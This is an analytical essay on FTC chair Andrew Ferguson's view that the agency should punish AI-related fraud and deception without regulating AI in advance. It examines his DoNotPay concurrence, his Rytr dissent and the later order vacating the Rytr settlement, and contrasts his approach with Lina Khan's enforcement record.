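# Andrew Ferguson's position that the FTC should police AI fraud and not regulate AI in advance

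## What Ferguson argues and the law he relies on

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Andrew Ferguson, its chair since January 2025, thinks the agency should punish people who use AI to cheat consumers and companies that lie about their AI products, but that it has no power to regulate AI as such. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 15 April 2026 that the FTC enforces consumer protection law "in the AI space, but not against AI qua AI". He said the agency must not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator", and the first reason he gave was that this is "not what our laws allow".

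Under Ferguson's approach, the FTC acts on AI only when someone uses it to commit fraud, or when a seller makes false claims about what an AI product can do or fails to disclose something buyers needed to know. He leaves broader regulation to Congress, and said the FTC will enforce AI rules if Congress passes them.

### The commission and Section 5

Before joining the FTC, Ferguson clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas, served as chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell and then became solicitor general of Virginia, according to his host's introduction in the Free State Foundation's *New Directions in Competition and Consumer Protection Policies* (2025), the transcript of a conference talk. He joined the commission in April 2024. President Joe Biden, a Democrat, appointed Ferguson, a Republican, because the law allows no party more than three of the five seats.

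The chair sets the agency's agenda, but any major decision needs a majority of the sitting commissioners, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained in May 2025. In 2024 Democrats held that majority, and Ferguson wrote many dissents. President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats in March 2025, and Melissa Holyoak, a Republican who had joined several of Ferguson's dissents, later left for another federal job. By the 2026 hearing, only Ferguson and Mark Meador remained on the commission. The two can still act because, under the agency's rules, when fewer than three commissioners remain, all of them together form a quorum.

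The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act. It bans unfair methods of competition, which is an antitrust matter, and unfair or deceptive acts or practices, the ban that matters most here. Section 5 does not name any technology.

The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The company need not have meant to deceive anyone.

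Congress added a separate three-part test for unfairness to the act in 1994. The conduct must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. This test can cover conduct that involves no lie, such as charging people's cards without permission, whereas selling a chatbot as a licensed doctor is a deception problem.

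Ferguson is much more comfortable with deception cases. Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Pick Wants to Avoid AI Crackdown, Target ‘Censorship’* (2024) that he had generally supported cases where the deception was clear. He backed the case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and opposed the one against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews.

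### From dissent to agency policy

Ferguson first wrote at length about AI on 19 September 2024, in response to an FTC report that called for comprehensive federal legislation on AI. The report followed a nearly four-year study of social media and video services under section 6(b), which lets the FTC order companies to supply information without first accusing them of anything. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) voted to publish the report and praised its account of data collection, but rejected most of the part on AI. He wrote that consumers already had contract, tort and civil rights law, along with statutes on credit reporting and equal access to credit, and that it should usually make no difference whether a person or software made the decision at issue. He argued that legislators could pass new laws if the existing ones fell short,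 but that the report had not identified any shortfall. He allowed that a time might come for comprehensive AI legislation.

Ferguson made the same point six days later in his Rytr dissent, where he wrote that the law should punish people who lie with generative AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) quoted this passage when it briefed clients on the new chair.

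As chair, Ferguson made the argument abroad. His *Competition in the 21st Century* (2025), a speech to competition officials in Edinburgh on 7 May, compared regulation to a sledgehammer and enforcement to a scalpel, a comparison he borrowed from Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department. He urged his audience not to assume the worst about AI and write rules on that assumption. About a week later, he promised restraint on AI governance and continued action against fraud in written testimony to the House of Representatives. The IAPP pointed out that this testimony, unlike a chair's speeches, represents the FTC's official view. His *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), for a forum in Seoul on 3 September, repeated much of the Edinburgh speech almost word for word and asked the world's regulators for "regulatory optimism".

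In his speeches, Ferguson mostly argues that regulating AI early would be unwise. At the Senate hearing in 2026 he added, more forcefully than before, that the FTC would exceed its powers if it tried. Under his predecessor, Lina Khan, the FTC had drafted a rule on AI and algorithmic pricing that it never published. Ferguson told the senators that the agency's economists had made a preliminary estimate of the rule's costs and that they were "staggering". Senator Ted Cruz said the figure in press reports was more than $65 billion over ten years. Ferguson said the analysis was privileged, so nobody outside the agency can check it, and neither man mentioned what benefits the economists had set against the costs.

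Taken together, the speeches and testimony amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Congress has not given the FTC authority over AI as such.
2. Nobody yet understands AI well enough to write good general rules for it.
3. Acting against particular harmful conduct is better targeted than writing rules in advance.
4. Established companies use regulation to shut out their rivals.

Ferguson's only legal claim is about the FTC's authority. His other arguments are about policy, and if they are right, Congress should also be cautious about regulating AI in advance.

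### Whether the FTC has the authority

At the Technology Policy Institute's *Fireside Chat with the New FTC Commissioners*, a panel in Aspen in August 2024, Ferguson said that Congress should decide what conduct to prohibit or require, and that agencies should enforce those decisions and fill in small gaps. He reasoned that commissioners have no constituents and that the people they govern cannot vote them out. A general code for AI would go far beyond filling small gaps. Mufarrige, an FTC official, cites him for the related point that consumer protection law should make businesses treat people honestly and fairly, and should not try to cure every perceived problem.

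Congress left Section 5 vague on purpose, which is a problem for Ferguson's argument. Cruz, who agrees with Ferguson about AI, said when he opened the 2026 hearing that Congress declined to define the key terms because it expected the commission to develop them case by case, with the courts as a check. Holyoak, sitting beside Ferguson in Aspen, made a friendlier version of the point when she said that Section 5 had proved flexible and that the FTC was already applying it to AI. Khan has pressed the point hardest. In *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) introduced an interview about her op-ed, in which she argued that the government has plenty of laws to check the AI giants and should use them.

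Ferguson can accept nearly all of this. He said in Aspen that agencies should exhaust existing law before they ask Congress for more, and he brings AI cases under Section 5 himself. But he denies that a word like "unfair" lets a handful of commissioners write standing duties for a whole industry. He also worries that an agency that keeps losing on aggressive theories loses credibility with judges. The line he draws between bringing cases and writing rules seems reasonable but blurry, because a long enough run of cases against AI companies starts to work like a set of rules.

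It is less clear whether he would apply the same limit to subjects he cares about. His 2024 statement complained at length about left-wing bias in chatbots. Mithal told Bloomberg Government that the FTC could act against such bias only if it was deceptive or unfair, and that it was an open question what authority the agency would use. Ferguson said in March 2025 that the FTC is not "the censorship police" and that he was looking for collusion, abuse of market power and companies that break their own terms of service. That broadly fits his theory, but he was talking about online platforms, not chatbot output.

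He also justified restraint to the senators by saying that an all-purpose AI regulator would not fit the president's priorities. Unlike a limit in the statute, that reason can disappear when a new president is elected. Attorneys at the firm Wiley make the general point in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes the agency's enforcement more responsive to changes of administration.

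### Whether to wait

In the 2024 statement, Ferguson wrote that "neither AI's creators nor its would-be regulators really understand it". Rules written without that understanding would rest on guesses, and he thinks bad guesses could stifle the first serious competition that the big technology companies have faced in decades, or drive developers to countries hostile to the United States. In Seoul he applied the same caution to antitrust cases, since a fast-moving market may make a lawsuit outdated before it ends.

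But if nobody understands AI, nobody knows that its harms will be small, or slow enough for litigation to address. Ferguson himself has described how waiting can do harm. He told the Free State Foundation audience that antitrust enforcers had for years left the big technology companies alone, for fear of ruining a source of wealth. By his account, this led to giant monopolies and then five years of litigation to deal with them. He said he wanted to avoid both Europe's red tape and a reflexive hesitation about the government ever stepping in.

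Ferguson argues that the FTC should watch, study, and bring cases where it finds abuse while it holds off on regulation. He told the senators that he would rather finish a study of chatbots and children, and let the findings guide enforcement, than rush in as he thinks Europe has. His position on legislation has changed very little. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that on 25 September 2026, days before news outlets confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI developers, Ferguson still thought it too early for new laws. He thought the time might come once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient.

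That condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because the clearest proof that existing law is insufficient would be a serious harm that it failed to prevent. For the worst harms people have in mind, a law passed after such proof would come too late.

### Enforcement after the fact

Lawyers call rules that bind companies before any harm occurs *ex ante*, and action against particular conduct afterwards *ex post*. Ferguson prefers ex post enforcement because, as he said in Seoul, it requires the government to identify specific injurious conduct, gather evidence that it is actually harming consumers or workers, and fit the remedy to that conduct. This leaves everyone else undisturbed, whereas an ex ante rule applies to careful and careless companies alike. He called the effect of such rules a "costly dragnet".

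Ferguson's main example is Europe. In Edinburgh he cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which blamed regulation for part of the continent's stagnation, though Ferguson added that the gap with America has many causes. By the 2026 hearing he was calling the European Union's AI Act a disaster for innovation. He had weaker evidence for that claim, citing what he had learned from his foreign counterparts. Draghi's report can hardly show the act's effects, because it came out in September 2024, a month after the act entered into force and before its duties applied to anyone.

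Ferguson concedes, in Edinburgh and again in Seoul, that enforcing the law after the fact "will not catch every competition problem". He accepts missing some problems in exchange for precision, provided that enforcers are vigorous. He was speaking of antitrust, but there is no obvious reason why the approach would miss fewer problems in consumer protection.

The ex post label also fits Section 5 less well than it fits antitrust law. Unfairness includes conduct that is only "likely" to cause substantial injury, and a deceptive practice need only be likely to mislead. Congress therefore let the FTC act before anyone has lost money. In his speeches, Ferguson uses a stricter standard, requiring evidence that conduct is actually doing harm.

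In consumer cases, Ferguson insists on proof. Zweifel-Keegan summarizes the Rytr dissent as requiring proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and the IAPP noticed that Ferguson's House testimony on privacy used "substantial injury" where one would expect "unfairness". On a generous reading, Ferguson accepts that the FTC may act on a likely injury but wants evidence that the injury is likely and not merely imaginable. If so, the disagreement may be mostly about how much evidence is enough, because the technology is so new.

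Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC generally cannot win refunds for consumers in an ordinary Section 5 case. Ferguson has asked Congress to change this ever since his confirmation hearing. When Senator John Curtis urged him at a 2026 hearing to withdraw two draft rules on the earnings claims that direct sellers make, he would not rule out reviving them, because a rule would let the agency return money to consumers. He said any such rule would cover only fraud. He also acknowledged that an explicit duty to disclose would help with labels that show where a product was made, because cases over what a seller leaves out are harder than cases over false statements. So he does see a use for some rules in advance, at least where the wrong is already familiar. Hughes (2026) reported in *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* that he also called at the same hearing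 for a federal privacy law for the FTC to enforce.

### Incumbents and their rivals

The last premise is an old one in economics, and Ferguson supports it by citing George Stigler's 1971 paper on regulation. Powerful companies lobby for rules that sound sensible but also raise their rivals' costs, and a well-meaning regulator may never notice. Ferguson said in Edinburgh that he had seen this himself as a senior Republican lawyer in the Senate.

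Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported Ferguson's reaction at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

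Suspicion is fair here, since an agreement among competitors to slow down is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. But whether Amodei is right that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months doesn't depend on who profits from the warning. Ferguson did not address the warning itself in his Georgetown remarks, as Godoy reports them. He came closer ten days later, when he said that even when the time for new law comes, the government should not listen only to the incumbents about how they would like to be regulated.

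Regulation also does not always favor incumbents. In a speech in Edinburgh, Ferguson attacked the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on very large platforms but not on their smaller rivals. It is hard to see how that law protects Google or Apple. He complained that five of the seven companies it covered were American. He also objected that its criteria are rigid and its remedies do not fit the injury, which are the same arguments he makes for ex post enforcement. In the same speech he said that he was "not categorically opposed to regulation" and that narrow rules for specific markets or specific conduct might sometimes be appropriate.

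## DoNotPay and Rytr, the case he backed and the case he opposed

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five AI-related cases. Ferguson voted for four and against one. His statements on DoNotPay and Rytr show most clearly where he thinks the agency's power over AI companies ends. In December 2025 the agency adopted his reasoning on Rytr.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold an online subscription that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer" and that for a time cost $36 every two months. It told customers they could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website displayed a glowing quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site that the newspaper hosts for young people.

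According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the product was much cruder than that. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about the incident. If she typed in further questions or concerns, the chatbot returned a stock message about updating her profile and then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had hired no lawyers to test them. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it could not do so.

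All five commissioners voted for the case, and DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has evidence. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* is dated 14 January 2025, when Khan was still chair. Ferguson was chair by 11 February, when the agency announced the final order and MLex published *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025).

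Ferguson wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that he was "happy to vote for this complaint" against DoNotPay and that businesses exploiting the hype about AI should expect "a knock on the door". He wrote separately so that nobody would confuse the case with "the regulation of AI qua AI". He argued that the FTC was holding DoNotPay to the standard of honesty that applies in every industry, and that its action affected AI only incidentally.

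That seems right, because the case would have been the same if DoNotPay had employed untrained clerks and advertised them as lawyers. The order also left the company free to sell its chatbot, as long as it described the product honestly. The order does make some indirect demands on the technology, since qualified people must test the product objectively before DoNotPay can compare it to a professional, but this requirement applies only if the company makes that comparison.

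Ferguson added that he did not mean his vote as support for the State Bar of California's accusation that DoNotPay had practiced law without a license. He doubted that protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built software that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised software that did less.

### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for things like emails, blog posts and story plots. One template, launched in April 2021, wrote testimonials and reviews. The user typed in a product name or a few keywords, picked a tone and a level of "creativity", and got up to three drafts. Unlimited output cost $29 a month. Rytr had withdrawn the template by the time the FTC announced the case.

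The three Democratic commissioners based their case against Rytr mainly on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which a supplier is liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers. They added a second count of unfairness, but nobody accused Rytr of lying to its customers.

The majority's best evidence was the details the tool made up. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC, Complaint* describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection and got a review by a self-described roofer who had used the company for over two years. The users had typed none of these details, so the majority alleged that a review posted as generated "would almost certainly be false".

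The majority also cited 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another had produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The majority concluded that the tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use and that its likely only use was to help people post fake reviews.

The commission's published explanation, the Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), described a service intended to generate unlimited review content that would almost certainly be false if users posted it. The advocacy group Truth in Advertising supported the case, arguing in its *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) that fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, were making markets less efficient. Lawyers for businesses were warier,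 and the title of Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* suggests that firm's view.

Rytr also settled without admitting liability. The commission approved the FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC, Decision and Order* by three votes to two and issued it on 16 December 2024. The order required no payment, but while DoNotPay had to change what it said about its product, Rytr could not sell or advertise, for 20 years, any service dedicated to generating customer reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose.

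### Ferguson's dissent

The doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had sold falsely labeled "wool" garments to retailers who knew the labels were false. The company argued it had therefore deceived nobody. The Court held it liable anyway, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argues that the doctrine has traditionally covered two kinds of case. In the first, the supplier sells something inherently deceptive, such as mislabeled art, or something useful only for breaking the law, such as the punch boards that retailers once used to run illegal lotteries. In the second, the supplier provides misleading marketing material that others repeat to consumers, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. Ferguson wrote that Rytr fit neither description because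 it had made no false statements and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review.

Ferguson argued that if it is illegal to sell a tool merely because somebody could use it to lie, then it is illegal to sell pencils, printers and word processors. He found support in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), a copyright case. The Supreme Court held that Sony did not break the law by selling Betamax recorders, which people could use to copy television broadcasts, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses.

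The comparison with pencils is the weakest part of the dissent. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's software supplied the content of the falsehood, such as the claim that the reviewer is an experienced roofer, and Rytr had built and advertised a template for writing reviews. Ferguson replied that people can treat the output as a first draft and correct it before they post it. That describes someone struggling to review a dog shampoo well enough, but it fits poorly with the subscriber who had 83,000 reviews.

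Ferguson's argument about the evidence was stronger. He accepted that selling a product with no reasonable lawful use would violate Section 5, and said he might have voted for the complaint if Rytr's tool were such a product. But the majority had asserted that it was without showing it. If the tool were useful only for faking reviews, one would expect the complaint to include at least one fake review that someone had published. It included none, and Ferguson knew of none.

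This gap doesn't settle the legal question, since Ferguson acknowledged that the FTC can prove deception without finding a consumer who was deceived. The volumes are also circumstantial evidence. But the FTC had the text of some reviews and knew which services they praised, so finding a few of those reviews online would have made its case much stronger.

Ferguson wrote that a company selling a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the buyer will use it to violate Section 5. He cited *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker had licensed its famous trademark to a company that used it to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's. An appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about this and did nothing. He also cited *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held file-sharing companies liable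 for copyright infringement because they had distributed their software to promote infringement, even though it had lawful uses.

He also cited the commission's own rulemaking against the majority. Earlier in 2024, the commission had removed a means-and-instrumentalities clause from its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, after commenters warned that the clause would make unwitting suppliers liable. It then proposed a new version that covered only suppliers who knew or had reason to know about the impersonation. A few months later, it charged Rytr without alleging any such knowledge.

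Finally, Ferguson argued that the case was not in the public interest. He thought it was too early for the FTC to move aggressively on AI, for the reasons he had given six days before, and that the case threatened free speech. The Supreme Court has limited the government's power to restrict the things people need to speak, such as paper and ink, and Rytr's product helps people write. He warned that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. The order covered only services built or promoted for writing reviews, which excludes Word. His objection is stronger against the theory, since a later commission might apply it more broadly.

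### Holyoak on unfairness

Ferguson's dissent dealt with the deception count and left unfairness to his Republican colleague, whose separate dissent he joined. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the majority had only speculated about injury. It had assumed that users posted the drafts without editing them, and had not shown that they posted any. If Rytr expected people to post drafts blindly, she asked, why did it offer them up to three versions to compare? (Three versions would also suit someone who needs a lot of fake reviews that don't look alike.)

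Holyoak also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. It saves people time, and some customers might never write a review without help. Even a wrong draft can be useful. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might see a made-up line about reduced shedding, remember that her own dog had started shedding more, and warn other buyers. So even if the FTC had proved a violation, she thought banning the whole service went too far.

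Her broadest complaint was that a company may settle a weak case because fighting it costs too much. Other companies then read the settlement and change what they do, even though no judge has tested the theory behind it. Nobody litigated Rytr, so the majority's theory remains untested.

In a footnote, though, Holyoak conceded that the complaint's high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used". The only question left is whether anyone used them, and it would be odd if people generated tens of thousands of reviews and posted none. The majority went too far in claiming that the tool had no legitimate benefits, but the dissenters asked for a lot of proof under a statute that requires only that injury be likely.

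### Applying Ferguson's test

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that writes product reviews.

A company that falsely advertises that its software checks every review against real purchase records is liable for ordinary deception, because the claim matters to its buyers. The FTC doesn't need to know what anyone did with the software. DoNotPay was a case of this kind.

(b) Its tool has no lawful use. For example, it might only invent customers and post five-star reviews in their names. The company is liable even if it never lies to a buyer, for the same reason that the makers of lottery punch boards were. A far-fetched lawful use would not protect the company, since Ferguson asks whether the product has any other *reasonable* use.

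(c) The tool has honest uses, but a roofing contractor asks the company's support desk for help posting 500 reviews from invented customers, and the company keeps him as a subscriber. The company is very likely liable, as the clockmaker was in *Waltham Watch*. Ferguson treated knowledge as the minimum the FTC must prove and did not try to list everything else it might have to prove.

(d) The company knows, as anyone would, that some people will misuse a review writer, but it has no reason to suspect any particular customer, so it is not liable. Ferguson groups this company with pencil makers, and he thinks Rytr belongs in the same group.

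The hard cases fall between (c) and (d), and Ferguson's wording makes them harder. At one point he requires that the seller "knows, or has reason to know" of the violation, but at the end of the same argument he writes that the government must at the very least show that the defendant "knew" he was taking part in one. If only actual knowledge counts, a company can protect itself by not looking at what its customers do. If having reason to know is enough, Rytr's own records might have met the standard, because they showed an account that had generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies.

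Another difficulty is that the tool invented details. If those details count as Rytr's own statements, Rytr looks like a supplier of misleading marketing material, which is one of Ferguson's two traditional kinds of case. Holyoak answered that users chose the tone and decided whether the review would be favorable and whether to post it, so any misrepresentation was theirs. That is plausible for a tool that drafts on request, but it becomes less plausible as the software supplies more of the content.

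### The order setting the settlement aside

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which an executive order had called for in January. In it, the White House told the FTC to ensure that investigations begun under the Biden administration did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", and to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden. In Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025), Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Biden, predicted "a free-for-all for the most connected companies".

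On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners left, voted 2–0 to set the Rytr settlement aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action to carry out the plan. Rytr had not petitioned for the change but consented to it. The FTC may reopen an order when the facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it, and the two commissioners relied on the public interest.

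The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the dissents. It lists three situations that can support a means-and-instrumentalities claim: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break the law. It finds that the complaint described none of these. The order acknowledges the allegation about subscribers with thousands of reviews, but objects that the majority never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using the reviews illegally. It also rejects the unfairness count because the majority had not adequately alleged a likely injury or shown that it outweighed the tool's benefits.

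The commissioners adopted the "reason to know" wording, the looser of Ferguson's two standards. Under that standard, a later commission could bring another case like Rytr if it alleged that the seller had seen the warning signs.

The order cites the complaint carelessly in one place. Ferguson and Meador wrote that the complaint itself acknowledges legitimate uses of the tool, including creating an editable first draft. But the paragraph they cite contains only the majority's accusation that the tool generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort".

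The Action Plan explains why the commissioners reopened the Rytr case when they did, but it adds little to the argument that the case was wrong. They reasoned that because Rytr had broken no law, the settlement did consumers no good, and so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. That reasoning depends almost entirely on the legal conclusion. They faulted the old majority for offering no empirical evidence about the tool's benefits, but offered none themselves about the burden on innovation, and relied instead on Ferguson's earlier warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

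Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, defended the decision in the FTC announcement, saying that condemning a technology because of its potential misuse was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) presented the decision as welcome clarity for AI companies. Anthony DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, treated the case as the model for the agency's new approach, which he called "narrower – but not passive" in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026).

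Consumer advocates were furious. In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters called the decision "a green light for scammers". That overstates it, because people who post fake reviews are still breaking the law. About half an hour after announcing the reversal, the FTC said it had sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations of its consumer review rule, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. But Winters has a point, because chasing the people who post fake reviews one at a time is slow while the tool that writes them stays on sale.

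Some lawyers worried more about the precedent. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* noted that the FTC had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify them. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* accepted that there were good-faith arguments for the reversal, but warned that past settlements were becoming less reliable as the agency lost its independence. Attorneys at Parker Poe, quoted by CFO Dive, cautioned companies that a future commission may bring cases over conduct that this one does not pursue.

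## How Ferguson's AI enforcement compares with Lina Khan's

Lina Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 until Ferguson replaced her in January 2025. When the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, she explained the five cases by saying that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Ferguson agrees, but he and Khan disagree about how far those laws reach and what the agency should do besides suing.

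Khan set out her view at an FTC technology summit in January 2024 (FTC, 2024). She argued that a handful of internet companies had gained enormous power in the mid-2000s at the expense of people's privacy and security, and that policymakers should not repeat those mistakes with AI. Ferguson tells a similar story about antitrust, but Khan drew broader conclusions from it. She wanted to pursue whichever company was "driving or enabling the lawbreaking" and could best stop it, even if that company never dealt with the victims. She also wanted the agency's orders to set "bright-line rules" on the data that goes into AI, and to make companies delete models as well as the data they had collected illegally.

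The Rytr complaint applied this idea of upstream liability to a writing tool, and Ferguson rejected it. But his FTC still pursues middlemen. In June 2025 the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it had facilitated tech-support scams. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, counts the case among the agency's work against fraud. So Ferguson does not object to upstream liability in general, and he objected to the Rytr complaint because it lacked proof of knowledge.

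### Harm without a lie

Khan's FTC went beyond deception in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its stores without reasonable safeguards, which led to false accusations of shoplifting. It treated this as an unfair practice and banned the company from using facial recognition for five years.

Ferguson had not yet joined the commission, so he never voted on the Rite Aid case. He might not have opposed it. Customers suffered a real injury that they could hardly have avoided, and the FTC acted afterwards against one company. The case came much closer to providing the evidence he demands than the Rytr complaint did. He might have objected more to the remedy, which barred the company from using a technology instead of requiring it to tell the truth.

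There is some reason to doubt that Ferguson's FTC would bring such a case. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, wrote that his bureau was developing theories of "concrete financial injury", while staying open to broader harms in areas such as children's privacy, precise location data and intimate images. A humiliating accusation in a pharmacy is not mainly a financial injury. The agency has not abandoned unfairness claims in general. In February 2026 it settled a case, begun under Khan, against Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. Two of the three counts alleged unfair practices. But the AI cases that Mufarrige cites as models all concern deception.

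Another facial recognition case suited Ferguson better. In December 2024 all five commissioners voted to charge IntelliVision with advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias without evidence to support the claim. Ferguson wrote separately that "bias" has several reasonable meanings and that unequal error rates do not necessarily amount to it. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. On this view the FTC doesn't need its own theory of algorithmic fairness, because it only holds a company to what it promised. The drawback is that this approach doesn't cover companies that make no claims about bias.

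### Whether Khan regulated AI in advance

Mufarrige cited Khan's summit speech as an example of calls for "uniform, ex ante rules of the road". Cruz had already made this complaint in September 2023, when he accused the FTC of a "lawless attempt at regulating AI" in the headline of a Senate Commerce Committee minority press release.

The FTC under Khan never issued a general rule on AI. Its closest public step was the commercial surveillance rulemaking it opened in August 2022. The rulemaking began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public whether to write a rule and what the rule might contain. PubKGroup counted 95 questions in the notice, on subjects including AI and automated decision-making. The notice was not binding, and Venable's *Welcome to the New Federal Trade Commission* lists the project among those that Khan's FTC left unfinished. Mufarrige announced in September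 2025 that the agency had "shuttered" the rulemaking, along with all the other AI-related rulemakings of the Biden years.

The "staggering" costs Ferguson described to the Senate were those of the unpublished proposal on AI and algorithmic pricing, not the 2022 surveillance rulemaking, as Lima-Strong's *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (2026) and Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* both show. Cruz said the proposal had much in common with Colorado's AI law and the EU's AI Act. The proposal may have grown out of the 2022 rulemaking, but neither Ferguson nor Cruz said so. If Cruz described it accurately, Khan's FTC was preparing to regulate AI in advance and either ran out of time or changed its mind.

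The stronger charge is that Khan made rules through settlements. Mufarrige called this "backdoor-legislating through settlement, blog post, or policy statement", and Khan's speech partly supports him. She cited the Rite Aid order to show how remedies could draw bright lines, then spoke of establishing "rules of the road for AI". An order binds only the company subject to it, but Khan openly wanted the rest of the industry to take notice.

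Ferguson's FTC uses some of these methods too. In February 2026 it issued a policy statement on checking children's ages online. It promised leniency under the children's privacy law to websites that meet certain conditions, such as deleting the data promptly and notifying parents. The statement eases a burden, whereas Khan usually added them, but websites will still read the conditions as instructions.

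### The report on AI partnerships

On the day of her summit speech, Khan opened a 6(b) study of the deals between AI developers and the companies that rent them computing power. The staff report came out on 17 January 2025, three days before Ferguson became chair. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

Ferguson voted to publish the partnerships report because he thought Congress and the public deserved to know how these deals worked. He did so even though he had refused to take part in a closed meeting the day before. He thought the outgoing Democrats were rushing through an agenda that voters had rejected, and he warned them not to be outraged when the new majority showed "equal vigor".

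Ferguson dissented from one section, in which the staff listed "areas to watch" and discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. The study had taken less than a year and covered five companies, and the staff had written that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond its scope. He told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Ferguson wrote that the commission "must not charge headlong to regulate AI", but that it also had to remain "a vigilant competition watchman" in case the big technology companies took control of the developers that might challenge them. He was right that the study was too small to support broad conclusions. Still, it is a little odd that he called for vigilance but objected when the staff listed what to watch, particularly since he acknowledged that they had hedged. He and Khan had similar views on this report, since both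 wanted the facts published and worried about the same companies.

### How the storefront cases ended

The other three cases in Operation AI Comply were against people selling ready-made online businesses. Customers paid for a store on a site like Amazon or Walmart, or for training in how to run one, and the sellers promised that AI would help make it profitable. All five commissioners had voted for each lawsuit, and Ferguson's FTC settled all three in 2025.

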